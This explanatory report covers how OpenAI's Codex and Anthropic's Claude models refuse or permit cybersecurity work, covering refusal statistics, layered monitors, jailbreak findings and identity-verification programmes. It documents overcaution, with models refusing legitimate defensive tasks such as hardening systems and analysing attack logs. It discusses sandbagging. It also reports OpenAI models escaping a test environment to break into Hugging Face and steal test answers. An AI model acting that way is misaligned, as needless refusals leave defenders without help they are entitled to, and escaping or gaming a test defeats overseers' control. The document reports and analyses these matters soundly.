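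The tradeoff between refusing malicious tasks and completing permitted ones is clearest in the June results for Sonnet 4.6 and its successor, Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 carried out 7.6% of malicious tasks, down from 23.4% for Sonnet 4.6, but it failed to complete 8.5% of permitted tasks, up from 2.7%.

Whether this was an improvement depends partly on how many malicious and permitted requests an assistant receives. Suppose that for every malicious request there are 20 permitted ones that look similar. Out of 100 malicious and 2,000 permitted requests, Sonnet 5 would carry out about 16 fewer malicious ones than Sonnet 4.6 and fail about 116 more permitted ones, or roughly seven for each malicious program prevented. Most people would accept this if the program were ransomware that could shut down a hospital, but perhaps not if the attacker could easily get the program elsewhere.

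As with Copilot's word list, the refusals mainly affect a small group. Someone who tests systems for a living might make 50 such requests a week. At the June rates, about four would fail each week with Sonnet 5, compared with one every five or six weeks with Mythos 5.

Developers don't always have to give up one rate to improve the other. In the June results, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both, and Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were evidently better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Greater ability alone doesn't seem to explain this, because Mythos Preview completed the fewest permitted tasks of the five models, even though it belongs to Anthropic's most capable class.

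Training on malicious requests may also raise refusals without making models much less useful, though the evidence about usefulness is limited. Training models to refuse with part of MOCHA, another of the thirteen collections, raised rejection rates on other collections by up to 32.4%, and the models did as well as before on two standard programming tests. Those tests consist of ordinary exercises, so a model that had started to refuse penetration testers would still pass them.

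Asking a question is sometimes better than refusing or complying. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did when a request could be harmful, for instance by asking what the user wants the result for. An honest user can answer in one sentence. The model can't check the answer, so a question would do little to stop a determined liar, but it could prevent some needless refusals. A judge that marks responses only as refused or complied has no obvious way to score such a question.

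### Accepting a task and doing it badly

A model could also accept a task and quietly do worse work than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1.

A refusal test could easily miss this behaviour, because the judge would see code in the answer and count it as compliance. The behaviour can also be worse for the user than a refusal. If an assistant declines to write a vulnerability scanner, a defender can ask a colleague or use another tool, but a defender who unknowingly gets a weak scanner may run it, find nothing, and conclude that the system is safe.

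## Limits on security work in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude

In 2025, OpenAI relied largely on training to stop its coding agent, Codex, from writing malware. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used monitors to detect risky security work and asked professionals to prove their identity before giving them the most advanced help.

### Training Codex to refuse malware

The first Codex model, codex-1, came out in May 2025. OpenAI already trained its models to refuse requests such as building a website to sell illegal drugs, and for Codex it added a more detailed policy on malware. According to the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), OpenAI automatically generated prompts, code and computer set-ups involving malware. It used these to train the model to refuse the most dangerous requests, to give only background or defensive help with some others, and to handle dual-use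 requests without refusing too many.

OpenAI's codex-1 refused 97% of the tasks in a large synthetic test and 98% of those in a second set put together by OpenAI's policy experts. GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, refused every task in the experts' set, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025).

These scores are higher than those Anthropic reports for Claude Code, but the tasks were different. OpenAI also gave no separate figure for harmless requests. The synthetic test included ambiguous and dual-use prompts, and a good assistant should presumably answer some of them, so the 97% refusal rate could include needless refusals.

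OpenAI used other safeguards besides refusals. The first Codex had no internet access while it worked, so it couldn't attack websites itself. OpenAI also ran one monitor for malware requests and another for other forbidden tasks, but published no error rates for either.

### The layers around GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for its predecessor.

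OpenAI sorted risky security requests into three groups. Low-risk dual use covers ordinary or educational work that might also help an attacker. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation (using a flaw to break into a system) and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include writing working malware and stealing passwords or data from other people's systems.

The first layer is the model's training, which is meant to make GPT-5.3-Codex answer low-risk requests in full, leave the most dangerous details out of its answers to high-risk ones, and refuse harmful actions. The user sees only the model's reply.

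The second layer is a monitor that works in two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything about cybersecurity, and a slower model then assigns it to one of the three groups, if any applies. OpenAI can send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at security work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users, the command-line tool shows a notice when this happens, and users can report a mistake from inside Codex. At launch, only a test version of the tool had the notice, so some users could have received weaker answers without knowing why.

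The third layer applies to the account. OpenAI adds up the monitor's flags over time, and people review some of the most serious cases. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced security help, or suspend or ban the account.

The fourth layer, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives professionals a way to keep access to the model's advanced abilities. Any logged-in user can use these at first, but people who often do high-risk dual-use work must verify their identity. Individuals do this on the ChatGPT website, and a company can ask its OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Approved users can then use the model for work such as penetration testing and reverse engineering malware.

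In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI forbids even verified users from creating malware, stealing data or testing systems without permission. The company also admits that earlier restrictions caused friction for people working in good faith.

### How often OpenAI's monitor was wrong

Unlike GitHub, OpenAI published error rates. In tests on difficult examples, the second stage of the monitor caught 88.8% of the model's risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. For users' prompts, it caught 77.8% of the risky ones, and 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky.

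About three in four flagged answers should therefore have passed. OpenAI chose examples that were borderline or that an earlier version of the monitor had misclassified, so these figures don't show how the current one performs on everyday work, where risky requests are rarer but harmless ones are easier to recognise.

OpenAI accepted these false positives to miss less. But it also lists them among the remaining security risks, because reviewers who check many harmless cases may take longer to find a real attacker.

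The monitor also had gaps. Testers working for OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks and found six that worked on all the sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute found a broadly effective one in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it could still detect and ban people who used them.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

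OpenAI soon offered verified users models that refused fewer requests. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes the first expansion of the program, which also added access levels. Neowin (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber followed as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use its models in services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

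By August, the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security safeguards. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for advanced research. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model.

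In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two safeguards that go beyond those of February. In some higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors patterns inside the model and can pause an answer while a second check determines whether it is harmful. If an account seems risky, OpenAI can also switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use work.

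The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue. Axios reported the GPT-5.6 Sol figures for advanced requests.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Not stated | 100 | Not stated | 100 |
| Proving that a flaw can be exploited | 5 | 90 | 2.4 | 92 |
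| Testing defences by simulating an attack | 8 | 66 | 7.4 | 76.9 |
| Advanced security requests | 1.5 | 2 | Not stated | 3.5 |

Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable to decide what to fix first. Astra completed about one in forty of these tasks with standard access and more than nine in ten with Daybreak Blue, which requires approval. However, approval makes hardly any difference for the most advanced requests.

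Astra also resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about cybersecurity, compared with 59.0% for Sol. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had used attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models.

On November 5, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. The company says it trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set for a test. GPT-6.2 followed later that month, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes another assessment against the Critical level.

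### What triggers Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but adds classifiers for cybersecurity and a few other subjects, such as biology.

Anthropic (2026) explains in the two models' system card that when a classifier is triggered, its apps reroute the request to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and tell the user which model answered. Software that connects to Fable directly instead gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on rerouting.

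Anthropic later published the four categories that its security classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
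| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack, taking malware apart | Allow |

This was stricter than OpenAI's approach in February, because Anthropic meant to block high-risk dual-use work for everyone using Fable. Anthropic also accepted more false positives than it had with its earlier models.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without rerouting. It acknowledged that it might block some harmless requests at first. It said it was working on improvements but had wanted to release the model safely as soon as possible. The 95% figure covers all users, so it isn't a good measure of how often people who work in security are rerouted.

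Anthropic also faced pressure to block more. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls that month to stop the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's security safeguards. A company has a strong reason to tolerate false positives if a missed attack could stop the distribution of its product.

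### How a professional gets access to Claude

Anthropic's counterpart to Trusted Access is the Cyber Verification Program. It began with one level of access and has had three since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each level allows.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
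| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires evidence of security work. An established testing firm can show, for example, that it recently received public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

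Successful applicants get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may still stop some work that a tier allows. It forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default it keeps members' data to monitor for misuse. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login, because a stolen account would give an attacker the same access as its owner.

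### Developers who were blocked

In April 2026, security researchers complained that Claude Code was blocking their work, and one called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. Even a simple follow-up message could fail if the classifier had flagged something earlier in the conversation, so researchers had to start again.

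In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, another researcher, Helton, describes a block that came with an explanation and a link to the verification form. Anthropic approved the application a few days later. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that a researcher was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours, and concludes that the block was the right decision.

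Developers who reached Claude through another company's tool had more difficulty. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, people building security software complained that most of their prompts to Opus 4.8 failed. Anthropic's form sent them back to Cursor. Cursor replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to Enterprise teams first. Anthropic now lets people apply through other companies' tools, but only if the tool supports the programme.

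The classifiers may have worked as intended when they blocked work in Becker's sessions, because exploit development falls into Anthropic's high-risk category. A legitimate researcher loses the same working time whether a block is intended or mistaken.

### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of prompts from a student cyber defense competition, gives a better idea of how often models refuse defenders, though it tested models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the 2,390 prompts, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The overall rate was 12.2%.

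Refusals were most common for important defensive work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an attack. These rates may be a little high, because the researchers also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the difference wasn't mainly due to harder or riskier tasks. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often make them falsely.

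The models refused half the prompts that combined a claim of permission with words such as "exploit", the highest rate in the paper. Going by the other published rates, there were only about ten such prompts, so this rate needs more caution.

Newer models haven't ended the complaints. In August 2026, Axios reported that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

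### The break-in at Hugging Face

The students had no refusals when they asked about log analysis, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had trouble using AI for this in July 2026. An AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, and the security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models on the record of the incident. The record contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords and keys in the record never left the company.

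Hugging Face didn't name the models that had failed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, the blocks were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, which classes log analysis and responding to an attack as benign.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with fewer refusals and without its usual monitors. The models broke out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

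The incident supports both sides of the argument because safeguards hindered the defenders, but the attack came from models running without their normal safeguards. Based on tests it ran after the attack, OpenAI said the safeguards in its public products would have prevented it.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access. Earlier membership might have helped with OpenAI's models, but a company can't easily apply during an attack. This attack spread over a weekend, and even Anthropic's fastest tier has a two-day target for applications. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

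Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical. He told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his complaint is consistent with what the company's security team had just experienced.

### Who gains and who loses from identity checks

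The best argument for checking identity is that a passport or company registration is harder to fake than a typed claim of permission, and that checking it makes it harder for a banned user to return.

OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious user might still pass its vetting or that its verification company might make a mistake. Even a correct identity check doesn't prove that a particular test is authorised. Anthropic asks companies' own red teams (staff who attack a system to test its defences) to confirm that someone responsible for the system approves each test in advance, but it must largely rely on their word.

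Established security firms gain the most, because they already have certificates, published work and staff who can handle the application. Even a highly skilled independent tester can get only Defense Access. AppSec Santa found that early approvals seemed to depend on public work tied to a specific organisation, which a newcomer is unlikely to have. People on Claude's free plan can't apply.

Access also depends on an organisation's location and customers. In an earlier October version of its programme page, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. OpenAI restricts access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions. These limits make sense where a government might seize the tools, but hospitals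 in those countries need protection as much as hospitals elsewhere.

Most programmers lose little. Anthropic says they don't need verification to review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts.

### What open-weight models change

None of these checks applies to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, so identity checks can withhold only the capabilities that the best commercial models have and open-weight models lack. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8, the model to which Fable reroutes flagged requests. If that holds for security work, anyone with the right hardware can get help about as good as Opus 4.8's without being monitored.

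David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued after the Hugging Face incident that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models readily handle. His argument is persuasive for reading an attack log, because blocking that task delayed the defenders without protecting anyone.

The argument is weaker for the newest abilities. OpenAI's Astra system card describes tests by the security company Irregular in which Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Restricting Astra therefore denies attackers a lot of hacking ability that they couldn't yet get from a model like GLM-5.2.

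Anthropic's rules partly depend on what other tools can already do. Fable's classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives the lowest score to a jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have. As open-weight models improve, Anthropic could allow more under the same rules.

Open-weight models don't help all defenders equally. Hugging Face had the computers and expertise to run GLM-5.2 itself, while a small business under attack may have neither. Such a business depends more on commercial models, so a false positive does it more harm.

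The checks mainly give defenders a head start. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. But a red team that waits more than two weeks for approval loses part of that head start.
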